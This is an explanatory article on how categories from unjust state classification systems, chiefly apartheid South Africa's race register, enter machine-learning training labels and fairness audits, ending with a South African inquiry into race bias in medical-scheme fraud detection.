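# Machine-learning labels inherited from unjust systems of state classification

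## How a state's categories enter a model

In machine learning, a label is the recorded answer for an example, such as "spam" for an email or "defaulted" for a loan. When the examples are people, the answers often come from government files, and governments have at times sorted people by coercion, or by procedures that courts and inquiries later condemned. South Africa's apartheid state assigned a race to everyone on its population register. The colonial government of India declared whole communities "criminal tribes". The Dutch tax office listed people as suspected fraudsters. Categories from these procedures, or their successors, now appear in the data that developers use to train models and that auditors use to check them for discrimination. This raises the questions of what a model learns from such a label, and what an auditor has shown by finding that a model treats the labelled groups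 equally. The answers depend on how models use labels and on what a given label records.

### Target labels and group attributes

Supervised learning is the usual method for building models that make predictions about individuals. A developer starts with examples of the form (x, y), where x is what is on file about a person (income, address, earlier claims) and y is the answer to be predicted. A learning algorithm then looks for a rule f whose guess, Ŷ = f(x), matches y as often as possible. *Classification*, a chapter in the fairness textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the best possible rule when all mistakes are equally bad, which is to guess "positive" for any combination of characteristics where more than half of people have a positive answer. If 70 of every 100 past claimants with a certain profile carry the label "fraud", this rule flags the next claimant with that profile.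 It would do so whether investigators had caught those 70 people lying or a clerk had marked them on a hunch, because the examples don't record how the labels were assigned.

An official category can enter a model as the *target label*, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Developers often treat target labels as *ground truth*, meaning they assume the labels are correct. In many fields, they have no labels that are known to be correct. According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), they then commonly train on past human judgments, such as hiring decisions, and the resulting model can inherit and amplify the evaluators' bias.

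A category can also enter as the *group attribute*, the column that divides people into groups when someone measures a model's fairness. The model may never receive this column. COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, did not use race as an input. When ProPublica journalists tested it for racial bias, they got each defendant's race from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. Benthall and Haynes observed that the long dispute over the tool largely ignored how the sheriff's office had obtained its racial statistics (*Racial categories in machine learning*, 2019).

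Leaving the column out may not keep group membership out of the model. The textbook chapter explains that many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership, and a model with enough of them can infer the group about as well as if it had the column. Without the column, auditors also lose the means to compare groups. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) accepts that race is a social construction but argues that important biases would become undetectable if institutions stopped measuring it. Some laws also require such comparisons. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) cites it as a precedent for its own audits against census benchmarks.

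### Three ways to compare groups

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes the standard practice, in which an auditor picks a fairness measure, computes it on test data and compares the result with a fixed threshold. Ferrara's criticism is partly statistical, because small groups give noisy estimates. More data would fix that, but it would not change where the dataset's columns came from.

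Three of these measures matter for inherited labels, and one invented example illustrates all three. An agency tests an admissions model on 200 people who once took its training course, 100 in group a and 100 in group b. Ŷ = 1 means the model would admit a person, A is the group attribute, and Y is the target label. The model would admit 34 people from group a and 18 from group b.

*Demographic parity* is the requirement that a model select the same share of each group:

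P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Here the shares are 34% and 18%, so the model fails. Auditors often report the gap as a *risk ratio*, the rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. The ratio here is 18/34, or about 0.53, well under 0.8, the warning line under the "four-fifths rule" in American discrimination law.

*Conditional parity* is the same requirement among people who are alike in some stated respect W:

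P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b)

Let W be schooling, and suppose that 60 people in group a finished secondary school and 20 in group b did. The model admits half of those who finished and a tenth of those who did not, whatever their group. That yields 30 + 4 = 34 in group a and 10 + 8 = 18 in group b. These numbers failed the earlier test, but the model passes when schooling is held constant. Whether the pass shows that the model is fair depends on whether schooling is a fair thing to hold constant. Corbett-Davies and colleagues put "legitimate" in quotation marks when they describe such factors in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), where their example is defendants with the same number of prior convictions. The textbook warns against conditioning on the mechanism by which the discrimination works. If a state rationed schooling by category, an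 auditor who holds schooling constant hides the effect of that rationing.

*Equal opportunity* applies only to people whose label is positive, and requires that the model select the same share of them in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Suppose the label is "completed the course", and 40 people in group a and 10 in group b have it. If the model admits 34 people from group a, including 32 of those 40, and 18 from group b, including 8 of those 10, it admits 80% of the people with the label in each group and passes. In fraud detection, the positive label is the undesirable one, and selection leads to an investigation. The people most at risk of being wronged are then those labelled "no fraud", so an auditor would also want to know whether the model flags them at equal rates in both groups.

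Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), who introduced the equal opportunity criterion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, had two objections to demographic parity. An institution can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. And if outcomes differ between groups, it rules out even a perfect predictor (Ŷ = Y for everybody), which they thought could hardly count as discriminatory because it matches what actually happened. The second objection is a good one when Y records what actually happened, but if Y is an official's verdict, a perfect predictor reproduces every verdict and still satisfies equal opportunity, with a true positive rate of 100% in every group. The textbook chapter acknowledges that parity on an inadequate target "does no good", and that if nobody can agree on an adequate one, the right step may be to suspend supervised learning.

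An auditor cannot tell from equal opportunity or demographic parity whether a model's labels came from an unjust system. Hardt and colleagues call these measures "oblivious" because they depend only on the joint frequencies of the protected attribute A, the label Y and the prediction Ŷ. Two tables with identical counts give the same result, even if one came from careful record-keeping and the other from persecution.

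### What a label records

People who worry about bad labels usually talk about label error. Whether that term is clear depends on what the label is supposed to record.

Some labels are imperfect records of a fact that exists without them. A person either under-reported her income last year or did not, whatever an inspector later records. Jacobs and Wallach, in *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), borrow from the social sciences the idea of a measurement model, which statistically links something that cannot be observed directly to recorded data. In such a model, an error is a mismatch between label and fact, and *label bias* is a mismatch that runs systematically in one direction, for instance against one group.

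Researchers can study errors like these by introducing them deliberately. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) took existing datasets, flipped positive labels to negative in the disadvantaged group, and trained models on the results, varying the bias from none to the maximum. Label bias damaged fairness considerably more than a shortage of examples from the group did, mainly by changing the share of the group's actual positives that the models identified. This method requires an initial set of labels that researchers can treat as correct.

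Other labels, such as "arrested", record an official's decision. That label may be a perfectly accurate record of what the police did, and it becomes doubtful only when someone treats it as a record of crime. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives the example of a heavily policed neighbourhood. A model trained on past arrests will correctly predict that a resident is more likely to be rearrested, but it will also wrongly suggest that the resident is more likely to offend. In the paper's simulation, a simpler model could predict offending better than a more complex one, because extra information that improves a forecast of arrests may only reflect how the police behave. The error comes from using arrests to measure offending, so a developer who wants only to forecast arrests has no label error to correct.

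Then there are statuses that exist only because someone assigned them. South Africa's *Population Registration Act* (1950) defined a "coloured person" as "a person who is not a white person or a native". No fact about a body or a family tree was waiting for an official to find it and write down "Coloured". The entry made the person Coloured in law, much as a vote makes someone a senator. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, has a general term for this, a status function, which is a function that something can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status. (The people on whom a state imposes a status need not welcome it; it is enough that police, schools and employers act on it.)

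A "Coloured" label could be wrong because a typist copied the entry wrongly into a database, which is a trivial error. It could also be wrong because an official broke the statute's own rules. If those rules depend on a person's appearance and acceptance by neighbours, one can in principle argue that the official misjudged either. But winning that argument shows only that the state should have assigned a different status under its own law. It does not uncover an underlying race that a better-run office would have recorded. A person might also describe herself differently from her entry in the register. Her description and the state's assignment are then separate facts, and neither is a faulty copy of the other.

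The standard remedies for bad labels, such as relabelling a sample more carefully or estimating how often labels flip, try to recover a correct value, which an assigned status does not have. A more consistent apartheid register would have been no more just, and inaccuracy was never the main objection to it. Benthall and Haynes sensibly treat race labels in general as events that happened at a time and place, and they want every dataset to state who classified the person, when and in what circumstances.

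The word "fraud" in an administrative file may stand for a claimant's lie, a caseworker's decision, or membership of a list that exists only because an office drew it up. A developer who finds the word in a column cannot tell which it means without knowing how the office worked.

### The looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking spent two decades studying how classifications change the people classified, who in turn change the classification. He called this the *looping effect*. His clearest example, which he retells in *Kinds of People* (Hacking 2006), comes from psychiatry. Around 1970, after a few sensational cases, some psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. At first, patients had the symptoms their doctors expected, and a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the mean number was 17. Psychiatrists revised their account of the disorder to include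 the higher numbers, therapists began to draw out more personalities as part of the treatment, and by 1991 there was a bar for people with the diagnosis.

Hacking argues that multiple personality was not a way to be a person in 1955 but was by 1985. Believers in the diagnosis and sceptics can both accept this without settling whether the disorder is real. Similarly, one can accept that millions of people live as members of a category, and value it, without conceding that the state discovered a real division when it drew the line. Hacking also insists that names do not have this effect by themselves, since institutions and experts sustain the loop. His essay *Making Up People*, in the London Review of Books, lists bureaucracy among the things that drive it, because the criteria an office uses to pick out, say, autistic children come to define what it is to fall under the category. He dropped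 his earlier notion that "interactive kinds" form a distinct class. On his view, no two categories need develop in the same way, so anyone who thinks a particular category has looped has to show how.

Benthall and Haynes describe, roughly, a cycle in which institutions in the United States assign people to racial categories and sort them by neighbourhood on that basis. The separated groups then encounter different schools, jobs and policing, and the differences in outcome feed back into the categories. A model trained on data from such a place can predict race accurately from address and income. The sorting made race predictable, so the model's accuracy is not evidence that the categories existed before the sorting.

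Tsou (2025) describes looping as a causal circle in which changes in the classified people eventually force a revision of the classification. A dataset also interrupts this circle, because its labels stay as they were on the day of collection while the people go on changing.

### When a label counts as inherited

Many official categories are crude but do not come from an unjust system. Calling a label inherited from such a system requires evidence on three points.

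For a category to qualify, the procedure that made it must have been coercive, or a court, a parliament or the government itself must have since condemned that procedure. The second condition admits procedures that ran under ordinary law in a democracy, as the Dutch one did. Multiple personality does not qualify because no state sorted a population by the diagnosis, however much it shaped its patients.

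Records must also show how officials decided who belonged to a category. Without them, nobody can tell whether a label reports conduct, a decision or a bare assignment, so a secret blacklist whose criteria are lost would be excluded. Such records are easy to neglect. Bowker and Star (1999) argue that as a classification becomes part of working infrastructure, its political origin grows harder to see and people take the category for granted. Their *Classification and Its Consequences* includes a long study of apartheid's race classification. A dataset that includes labels but no account of who assigned them is at a late stage of that process.

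Lastly, the category or a successor must appear in data that software or its auditors use today. A census heading that survives only in an archive does not qualify, however cruel its history. A category is a successor if its group boundaries, or its rule for assigning people to groups, come from the earlier procedure. It may have a new name and a new purpose, including *redress*, meaning measures that favour the people whom the old classification disadvantaged.

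## South Africa's race register, 1950 to 1991

South Africa had racial laws long before 1950, but it had no single official record of each person's race, and each law defined racial groups in its own way. *What's in a name?* (Posel 2001) gives the example of someone who counted as Coloured when looking for work and as a "native" when contracting a customary marriage. (Coloured is the South African term for people of mixed descent, though the state also put other groups under it.) People near the boundary between two groups could sometimes cross it. Some fair-skinned children of Coloured parents lived as white, a few of them only at work, and a 1936 law let an educated "native" petition for promotion to Coloured.

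The National Party came to power in 1948 with a policy of apartheid, the strict separation of races, and set out to stop people from moving between racial categories. Its Population Registration Act of 1950 gave every person one race for all purposes and recorded it on a central register. Officials used the entry to decide where people could live and work, which schools their children could attend, whom they could marry and whether they could vote.

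### Appearance and acceptance

The law originally had three groups, rather than the four that later became familiar. A white person was someone who "in appearance obviously is, or who is generally accepted as" white, but a person who looked obviously white and was generally accepted as Coloured did not count as white. A native was anyone who "in fact" was, or was generally accepted as, a member of an African people. Everybody else was Coloured, which at first included Indians and Chinese. In 1959 the government split the Coloured group into seven, which Erasmus, in *Negotiating racial boundaries*, lists as Cape Coloured, Malay, Griqua, Chinese, Indian, "Other Asiatic" and "Other Coloured".

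The Act did not specify what made an appearance obvious, or which people had to accept someone and how many. Some supporters of apartheid objected to this. One senator complained that the bill would make people white by common consent when everybody knew they were Coloured, and he wanted classification to be based on "blood". But a strict ancestry test would have threatened the status of many white voters. Speakers in the debates repeatedly pointed out that few white families could rule out mixed ancestry.

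In 1951 the Secretary for Native Affairs wrote that trying to establish everyone's race precisely would be "an uneconomical waste of time and money". The minister of the interior had already said, in December 1949, that "racial appearance and social habits, not birth certificates" must decide. An essay from the Helen Suzman Foundation names him as Eben Dönges and credits the racial definitions to Jan Raats, the Director of Census, whose office then had to apply them.

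Posel also quotes a minister who called the test "the judgement of society". She presents the phrase as part of the speech that introduced the bill, but she cites a debate in March 1967. The quotation therefore shows how the government explained the test after nearly seventeen years of using it, not necessarily what it intended in 1950.

### From census form to identity card

The register began with the 1951 census. The Act told the Director of Census to classify each person from the census returns and assign them an identity number. Although the decision was legally his, Posel found that the enumerator who had filled in the form usually determined the classification. Enumerators were temporary staff, and the government used the jobs to reward loyal white supporters, particularly in constituencies where voters worried most about racial mixing. Many had little education and had been out of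 work, and an official later described the classifiers as "raw teams".

The Director then issued an identity card to everyone aged sixteen or over. The card stated a white or Coloured person's race, or an African's ethnic group and tribe. Magistrates' offices kept lists of local residents' names and classifications, which anyone could inspect. The Act also let anyone object to another person's classification by paying a ten-pound deposit, which the state kept if the objection failed.

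The census assigned a race to millions of people, but not to everyone. In 1953 the Director delegated his power to classify to every official of the Department of Native Affairs, and in 1969 all public servants received it. Teams went to workplaces, stations and residential areas to classify people. According to *An appalling "science"*, by the South African History Archive (SAHA), the electoral officer in Cape Town classified white and Coloured people until a registration office opened there in January 1958. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999) draws on reports that the researcher Horrell wrote for the South African Institute of Race Relations. She described officials questioning people at the head of a queue, within earshot of those behind, and spending about twelve minutes on each case.

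Nobody reviewed these classifications unless someone appealed. The register recorded the outcome of a twelve-minute interview but not the official's questions, and no central file held the reasons.

### What officials counted as evidence

Posel used appeal files, newspaper reports, parliamentary debates and statements to the Institute of Race Relations to reconstruct how officials decided a person's race. They relied partly on physical evidence. Officials pushed a pencil into a person's hair to see whether it stayed there, and appeal boards sometimes called barbers to testify about texture. In 1955 a newspaper reported that officials were feeling earlobes, on the theory that Africans had softer ones.

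Much of the other evidence concerned how people lived. Classifiers asked about a person's schooling, work and wages, where their friends lived and who their children played with. They gave particular weight to what employers told them. One man wore a waiter's uniform to his hearing, and the Cape Town appeal board counted it against him because most waiters were Coloured. The *Cape Times* reported in 1956 that officials in Johannesburg took playing soccer or having a low bed as signs that a person was a native, and playing rugby or having a high bed as signs that a person was Coloured. Buying "European liquor" could count towards being classified as white.

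Speech also mattered in classification. People appealing against classification as natives pointed out that they spoke Afrikaans the way Coloured people did. Posel cites a clause requiring officials to consider a person's "habits, education and speech", along with deportment and demeanour, when judging whether they looked white. Parliament added this clause in 1967 (Government Gazette, 1967); it was not in the original 1950 Act, where Posel places it.

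Willie Vickerman had been to Coloured schools, lived in Coloured areas, done jobs that Coloured people did, and thought of himself as Coloured. The official who interviewed him classified him as a native because his wife was a native and because he came from Bechuanaland (now Botswana), where the official assumed only natives lived. Other people lost their white classification because of a school they had attended many years earlier, even though they looked white and their neighbours accepted them as white.

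Some of the more bizarre tests in Posel's account predate the register, so they are not records of how anyone compiled it. The official who boasted of identifying a Coloured man by the way he spat appears in a Senate debate of June 1950, and the magistrate who relied on the skin inside the arm appears in a newspaper from that April. The Act took effect in July. These stories show what white officials already believed when the register began, and perhaps what journalists and opposition politicians found quotable. The questions about schools, jobs and friends are better supported, because they recur in appeal files and in statements from the people whom officials questioned.

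Most of this evidence comes from disputed cases. For the great majority of people, an enumerator glanced at the family in its own neighbourhood and wrote down a race that seemed obvious partly because of that setting.

The officials' reasoning was circular. Earlier segregation had steered people into different schools, jobs and suburbs according to race. Officials then inferred a person's race from these, and the resulting entry on the register confined the person to the same schools, jobs and suburbs from then on. Race and schooling on the register are therefore correlated for two reasons. The state gave people worse schooling because they were Coloured, and it classified some people as Coloured because they had had that schooling. A statistician cannot tell from the correlation how much comes from each, which matters when an auditor compares groups "at equal schooling".

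Posel also reads the appeal transcripts as evidence that ordinary people shared this way of thinking. One family told the board that they ate meat, rice and vegetables at midday, "unlike natives". They may well have believed that this proved something about their race, but they were also trying to win their appeal before a board that counted such things. The transcripts are therefore better evidence of which arguments worked than of what appellants thought.

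### Objecting

The 1950 Act allowed a person to object to a classification at any time, in writing, with a sworn statement of the grounds. The Director had to refer the objection to a board of at least three people led by a judge or magistrate. The person could bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses. Anyone who lost could appeal to the Supreme Court within thirty days, and from there to its Appellate Division, then the country's highest court. The Otago Daily Times, in *Amendment Wiped Out* (1950), reported that an opposition amendment to widen rights of appeal passed by one vote after a recount, and that the House restored the government's version the next day.

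Parliament later restricted objections to racial classifications. Bowker and Star describe a thirty-day limit on objections as part of the original Act, but the encyclopedia entry *Population Registration Act, 1950* dates the limit to 1956, which fits the 1950 text. The 1967 amendment let the minister extend the limit to no more than a year and ended the public's right to object to other people's classifications.

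An appeal took fourteen months on average, according to Bowker and Star. Meanwhile, a child whose parents were seeking a white classification could not attend a white school. If she went to a Coloured school, the board could later use that as evidence that she was Coloured. Some families chose correspondence courses, where officials did not enforce segregation. Officials classified one Cape Town family as Coloured in 1961. The second daughter studied by correspondence for eight years, and her elder sister postponed her marriage to a white man. The family eventually won, after a stranger in Johannesburg read about them and lent them the money for the appeal.

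### How many people disputed their race

By May 1956 officials had dealt with 18,469 cases in which someone had objected to the race a person claimed. They classified 1,182 of these people as white, 9,642 as Coloured and 7,645 as "Bantu", then the official word for Africans. Bowker and Star quote these figures from a 1968 book by Brookes. The figures show how much of this work concerned the edges of the Coloured category, but not how many claims succeeded, because they omit the race each person had claimed.

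In 1968 the authorities reclassified 91 people from Coloured to white and 136 from Bantu to Coloured, all at their own request. They also moved 38 people to a lower-status group, 9 from white to Coloured and 29 from Coloured to Bantu, and only 4 of them had asked. In 1984 they reclassified 795 people, including 518 from Coloured to white, 89 from African to Coloured, 5 from Coloured to African, and 3 from white to Chinese or Indian.

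The sources disagree about whether disputes were common. Posel calls appeals "remarkably few and far between", while Bowker and Star report that about 100,000 people applied for reclassification and that few succeeded. Part of the gap is probably because they count different things. Posel compares formal appeals to the boards with many millions of classifications, whereas Bowker and Star count applications of any kind. They take their figure from older books and don't say which years it covers. There were roughly a million Coloured people when the Act came in, and most borderline cases involved them. If most applicants were Coloured, the total would equal about a tenth of that group.

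Evidence from the 1960s also suggests that the boards were busier than Posel implies. From August 1966 every citizen over sixteen had to be able to produce an identity card, so many people near the lines between racial categories who had stayed away from officials had to come forward. Hansard's *House of Assembly* (1967) lists 353 appeals pending on 1 March 1967, with 242 in the Cape, 88 in the Transvaal, 21 in Natal and 2 in the Orange Free State. That month the New Zealand newspaper Press, in *S.A. Bill Opposed* (1967), described the government's new amending bill as an attempt to halt an "increasing flow of appeals". Erasmus found a 1969 case about whether the Secretary for the Interior, who had by then taken over the Director's role, could decline to refer objections to the board because it had too many.

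Disputes over classification were rare overall but common among people whom the categories fitted badly. People who did not dispute their classification did not necessarily agree with it. Posel acknowledges that many could not appeal or did not dare to.

### In court

In the reported cases, people who reached the Supreme Court usually won. In 1967 the lawyer Bamford counted ten reported cases about which race a person should have, rather than about procedure. The court had upheld the board in only one, and he concluded that the boards had been too strict. Erasmus later searched the published law reports for the whole period and found 38 such appeals, heard between 1956 and 1974. The individual won 28 of them, including four of the five that the government had brought.

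| Change at issue | Appeals | Won by the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Black to Coloured | 10 | 9 |
| Coloured to white | 17 | 12 |
| Between Coloured subgroups | 11 | 7 |

These results do not give an error rate for the register, because the law reports print cases that set a precedent and few people had the money to take a case that far. Judges also often ruled on how a board had behaved. In the case of a Mr De Bruin, whom the board had classified as Bantu, the judge objected that it had asked leading questions of a seventy-year-old witness with a failing memory. Such a ruling shows that the board broke its own rules, but not how the court would have classified De Bruin after a fair procedure.

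Individuals won 21 of the 24 appeals heard before 1970 but only 7 of the 14 heard later, after Parliament had changed the rules.

### Torque

Vic Wilkinson, a jazz musician from Cape Town, had a Coloured father and a white mother. Officials first classified him as white, then reclassified him as Coloured under apartheid. They reclassified him twice more as he married women of different races and moved between neighbourhoods. He married abroad because South African law forbade the marriages. In 1984, when he was fifty, officials gave him his fifth classification, as Coloured, and gave the same classification to his wife Farina, previously classified as Asian, so that the couple could legally live with their children.

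Wilkinson's parentage stayed the same, but his marriage, his place of residence, and the office's interpretation of them changed. Accurate copies of his race from the register would have differed depending on the year they were made.

Bowker and Star use the word *torque*, the physicist's term for a twisting force, for the strain on a person whose life and official classification diverge. People grow up, marry, change jobs and move house, while their classification stays the same or changes under separate rules. The strain can occur without any label error.

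A well-known example is Sandra Laing, who looked darker than her white parents. In 1966, when she was ten, her boarding school expelled her and officials reclassified her as Coloured. She could then live with her parents legally only if they registered her as a servant. The family appealed, and after two years the state reclassified her as white, but white parents still did not want her in school with their children. By 1983 she was living with a Black man, and she applied for another reclassification so that this would be legal.

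Bowker and Star took most of their cases from newspapers and Horrell's reports, and describe them as extreme, so the cases show how severe the strain could be but not how common it was. Their concept of torque also misses the harm a category can do to people it fits. Most Africans never had a dispute about their category, so by this definition they suffered little torque, yet the pass laws and forced removals harmed them most.

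### Whether vagueness was a weakness

Lawyers at the time criticized the racial definitions. Suzman reviewed them in 1960, found no scientific basis for any of them, and wrote that Parliament was "attempting to define the indefinable". To make them workable, Bamford suggested that a tribunal first consider a person's appearance, and consider whether the person was generally accepted as white only if appearance did not make the answer obvious.

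Posel thinks such criticism overlooks how the Act's looseness made the system stronger. In her account, because the Act required no particular proof, the state could give the work to almost any white official, who needed no training and did not have to justify the result. Anything might count as a sign of race, so people learned to see race in everything, from furniture to sport. One lawyer, Landis, had already argued in 1961 that the ambiguity was deliberate and shifted the burden of proof onto the individual.

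The government's repeated efforts to tighten its racial definitions suggest that their looseness was not only a strength. Erasmus counts at least ten amending Acts and more than forty pieces of secondary legislation, some of them responses to court decisions that the government disliked. The case of David Wong shows why the government wanted tighter definitions. Wong was born in China to Chinese parents and lived in a white part of Durban. His neighbours swore affidavits that they accepted him as white, and he got a white identity card because general acceptance was enough under the 1950 definition. Under a 1962 amendment, acceptance no longer helped anyone who obviously did not look white, and a person who "freely and voluntarily" admitted to Coloured or native descent could not be classified as white unless the admission was untrue.

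Lawrence Pinkey had lodged an objection a few weeks earlier because officials had classified him as Chinese and he wanted to be classified as white. The Supreme Court of South Africa ended his case ten years later in *Pinkey versus The Race Classification Board* (1972). Parliament had by then backdated the 1962 definition, so the board applied it to him. The board thought he looked obviously white, but the provincial court thought he looked neither obviously white nor obviously not white. The Appellate Division did not need to decide how he looked. The Act had required Pinkey to set out the grounds for his objection, and he had sworn that his father was half French and half Chinese. The judges ruled against him because they treated this as an admission of Coloured descent.

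The 1967 amendment went further, classifying a person as white if both natural parents had been classified as white, and as Coloured if both were Coloured or if one was white and the other was Coloured or Bantu. Someone who claimed acceptance as white had to show that they were accepted as white at home, at work, socially and within the family. How the community had accepted a person on the day the census or registration form was filled in became permanent "conclusive proof". Sir de Villiers Graaff, the leader of the opposition, accused the minister of applying the rules of animal breeding to people.

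This suggests a way to settle the argument between Posel and the lawyers. The vague definitions helped the state classify millions of people quickly when nobody was checking, but they caused trouble in court, where officials had to give reasons and often had no good ones. Parliament responded by making new classifications depend on existing ones. After 1967 an official could often find a child's race by looking up the parents, whose own entries might go back to an enumerator's impression in 1951. The word "Coloured" stayed on the cards, but it now recorded descent, where a generation earlier it had recorded a judgment about looks and reputation.

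Some people who hoped to be classified as white also adapted by taking a job with an employer who did not look closely at identity cards, then moving to a mixed neighbourhood and joining a white church. This built up the record of acceptance that a board would want to see. Posel describes the categories as an instance of Hacking's looping effect, and this is one of the clearer examples.

Parliament repealed the Population Registration Act in June 1991. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission lists the repealing law as Act 114 of that year. Employers and statisticians kept using the four racial groups after 1994, but no office still decided who belonged to them. Posel pointed out ten years after the repeal that only adults old enough to have been through the old system had an official racial classification.

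## Apartheid's categories in employment law and in an audit of fraud detection

Seven years after South Africa repealed the race register, Parliament passed a law that depends on the register's categories. The Employment Equity Act of 1998 requires larger employers to give preference to black people, women and people with disabilities until the workforce reflects the population. It defines "black people" as Africans, Coloureds and Indians, but does not say who belongs to each group. Posel explains that because apartheid handed out schooling, jobs and land by group, a law meant to undo the damage has to favour the groups that suffered it. Some researchers similarly kept all four apartheid groups in their statistics, because nobody can tell whether a gap is closing if the groups being compared keep changing.

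### Who decides a person's race now

Posel asked who has the authority to say that a job applicant is Coloured when no office assigns races any more. She thought that either an employer or agency could apply criteria that someone else had set, or applicants could describe themselves. She doubted that self-description would work for redress, because a person whom apartheid had favoured could claim to be African or Coloured to get a job. The state would then have to define race again, despite the new constitution's commitment to non-racialism. She also suspected that looks would become the main evidence of race, because a person's work and way of life would count for less as black South Africans moved into the middle class and some white people became poorer.

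Under the Act's regulations, a worker declares a race on a standard form. If the worker refuses or gives inaccurate information, the employer may use reliable historical and existing data instead. The word "inaccurate" implies that a declaration of race can be factually wrong. For someone old enough to have had an identity card under apartheid, the historical data in a personnel file may well be the race an official assigned from a census form.

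The first of three disputes over the categories began when the Chinese Association of South Africa went to court because employers were excluding Chinese South Africans from affirmative action. Apartheid's population register had put most of them in a subgroup of the Coloured category, with the restrictions that category carried. In June 2008 the High Court in Pretoria declared that they fall within the Act's definition of "black people", and the government did not oppose the order. The case depended on how the state had treated the group, and nobody had to argue that Chinese people look black or think of themselves as black. This fits the purpose of redress better than it fits Posel's prediction about bodies, but the court was deciding about a whole group and did not have to say which individuals belong to it.

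The distinction between African and Coloured also matters, even though the Act covers both groups. The prisons department used national population shares as its targets, and Coloured people make up about 9% of the national population but around half of the Western Cape's. The department denied posts to Coloured staff in that province because it considered them already overrepresented. In 2016 the Constitutional Court held that the department had acted unlawfully by ignoring the regional population, but it accepted that an employer may turn down a member of a favoured group if that group is already well represented. A Coloured applicant can therefore benefit from being classified as African.

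Glen Snyman, a Western Cape teacher who campaigns against race classification, described himself as African when he applied for a principal's post in 2017. In 2020 the provincial education department charged him with misconduct on the basis that he was really Coloured, but dropped the case after a public outcry. To prove the charge, the department would have had to show that he was not African. It could have pointed to an earlier form on which he gave a different answer, or to his parents' entries on the register, but no current statute defines who is African. The withdrawal left open whether a self-description can be fraudulent without such a definition.

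An amendment in force since January 2025 strengthened the Act by letting the labour minister set numerical targets for each sector of the economy, which apply to employers with at least fifty workers. The Democratic Alliance, the second-largest party, has challenged this power in court as a system of quotas. Snyman objects to the state asking for anyone's race at all. Posel feared that each new use of the old groups would make them seem more natural, a worry that supporters of redress can share. Dropping the categories would also remove the usual way of finding out whether black workers are still at a disadvantage, and an inquiry into health insurance soon ran into this problem.

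### The complaints

Medical schemes are South Africa's non-profit health insurance funds. They usually pay doctors, physiotherapists and other providers directly. If a scheme later decides it should not have paid a claim, section 59(3) of the Medical Schemes Act lets it deduct the money from the provider's future payments. People in the industry call this a clawback, and they call the conduct that leads to it "fraud, waste and abuse". The law does not define that phrase, which is used for conduct ranging from billing for visits that never happened to using the wrong billing code.

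In May 2019 a group of providers said on national television that schemes were withholding their money because of their race. The Council for Medical Schemes, the industry's regulator, appointed a panel of three advocates to investigate. *Section 59 Investigation Interim Report* (Ngcukaitobi, Williams and Hassim, 2021) limits its findings to GEMS, a scheme for government employees, and to Discovery and Medscheme, two companies that together administer more than thirty schemes.

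The panel's terms of reference used the phrase "Black and Indian" practitioners, but the panel compared Black providers with everyone else because it thought the alleged difference in treatment was between those groups. *Section 59 Investigation Final Investigation Report* (Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams, 2025) uses "black" for people who identify as black, Indian or coloured. The Employment Equity Act combines nearly the same groups, although the report's definition does not mention Chinese South Africans. A single figure for the combined group cannot show whether African, Indian and Coloured providers fared differently from one another.

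### Three tools and the people who used them

Each organisation used software to flag suspicious billing. Discovery built its own Risk Rating Tool. GEMS paid a contractor, Metropolitan, which used a product bought from IBM. Medscheme licensed a model from Fair Isaac, the American company known for credit scores. Providers also came under suspicion through tip-offs, including calls to GEMS's Vuvuzela Hotline.

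After a provider was flagged, staff contacted the provider, often asked for more records, and then decided whether the provider was guilty. The panel collected the results of these decisions from 2012 to June 2019 but did not analyse the flags, so its data reflect the combined effect of the software, the informants and the investigators.

Suppose a scheme deals with 1,000 Black providers and 1,000 others. Its software and informants single out 40 Black providers and 20 others, and investigators find half of the suspects in each group guilty. That makes 20 findings of guilt among Black providers and 10 among others, a risk ratio of 2, although the investigators treated suspects alike. Now suppose the scheme singles out 30 from each group, and investigators find 20 Black providers and 10 others guilty. The ratio is again 2, but the investigators produced the whole difference. Someone who has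 only the records of guilty findings cannot tell these two cases apart.

The panel acknowledged that the data show "nothing about whether the Schemes correctly or incorrectly found" a provider guilty. As a label, "guilty" records an official's decision. Testing for equal opportunity would require data on who had really overcharged, including people nobody had investigated, and no such data exist. The panel argued that it did not need them, because even guilty people have a right not to suffer discrimination. That argument holds if a scheme pursued guilty Black providers and overlooked equally guilty white ones. But if a larger share of Black providers had broken the billing rules, a perfectly accurate system would also produce a ratio above 1.

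### Race by surname

The files identified providers by practice number and did not give their race. The panel's statistician, Zaid Kimmie, inferred it from surnames, a method researchers use in other countries. He classified a provider as "Not Black" unless the surname suggested otherwise. The other common method is to infer race from a person's address, but the panel expected it to work worse for doctors and therapists, who mostly live in middle-class areas.

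If Kimmie's method puts some Black providers in the other group by default, and these mistakes are unrelated to who was found guilty, the two groups become more alike and the ratio moves towards 1. He therefore concluded that his figures probably understated the gap. But the default does not correct for providers wrongly put in the Black group, and it probably works better for some parts of the combined group than for others. Many Coloured families have Afrikaans or English surnames that are also common among white people. Officials classified Willie Vickerman as a native and Vic Wilkinson as Coloured, and Snyman's employer insisted that he was Coloured, but a list of surnames would probably put all three under "Not Black". The "Black" group in the audit may therefore consist largely of people with recognisably African or Indian names.

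Discovery criticised the surname method, but it had itself inferred the race of its providers from names and other clues, then hired the accounting firm Deloitte to check the results. Deloitte reported in January 2020 that surname analysis was an inexpensive and efficient way to estimate race, and that an analyst could do it from a published list or from personal "experience or knowledge". The panel took this as support for Kimmie. Deloitte had also warned that nobody could measure the accuracy of the classifications with the available data, because there was no official record to compare them with.

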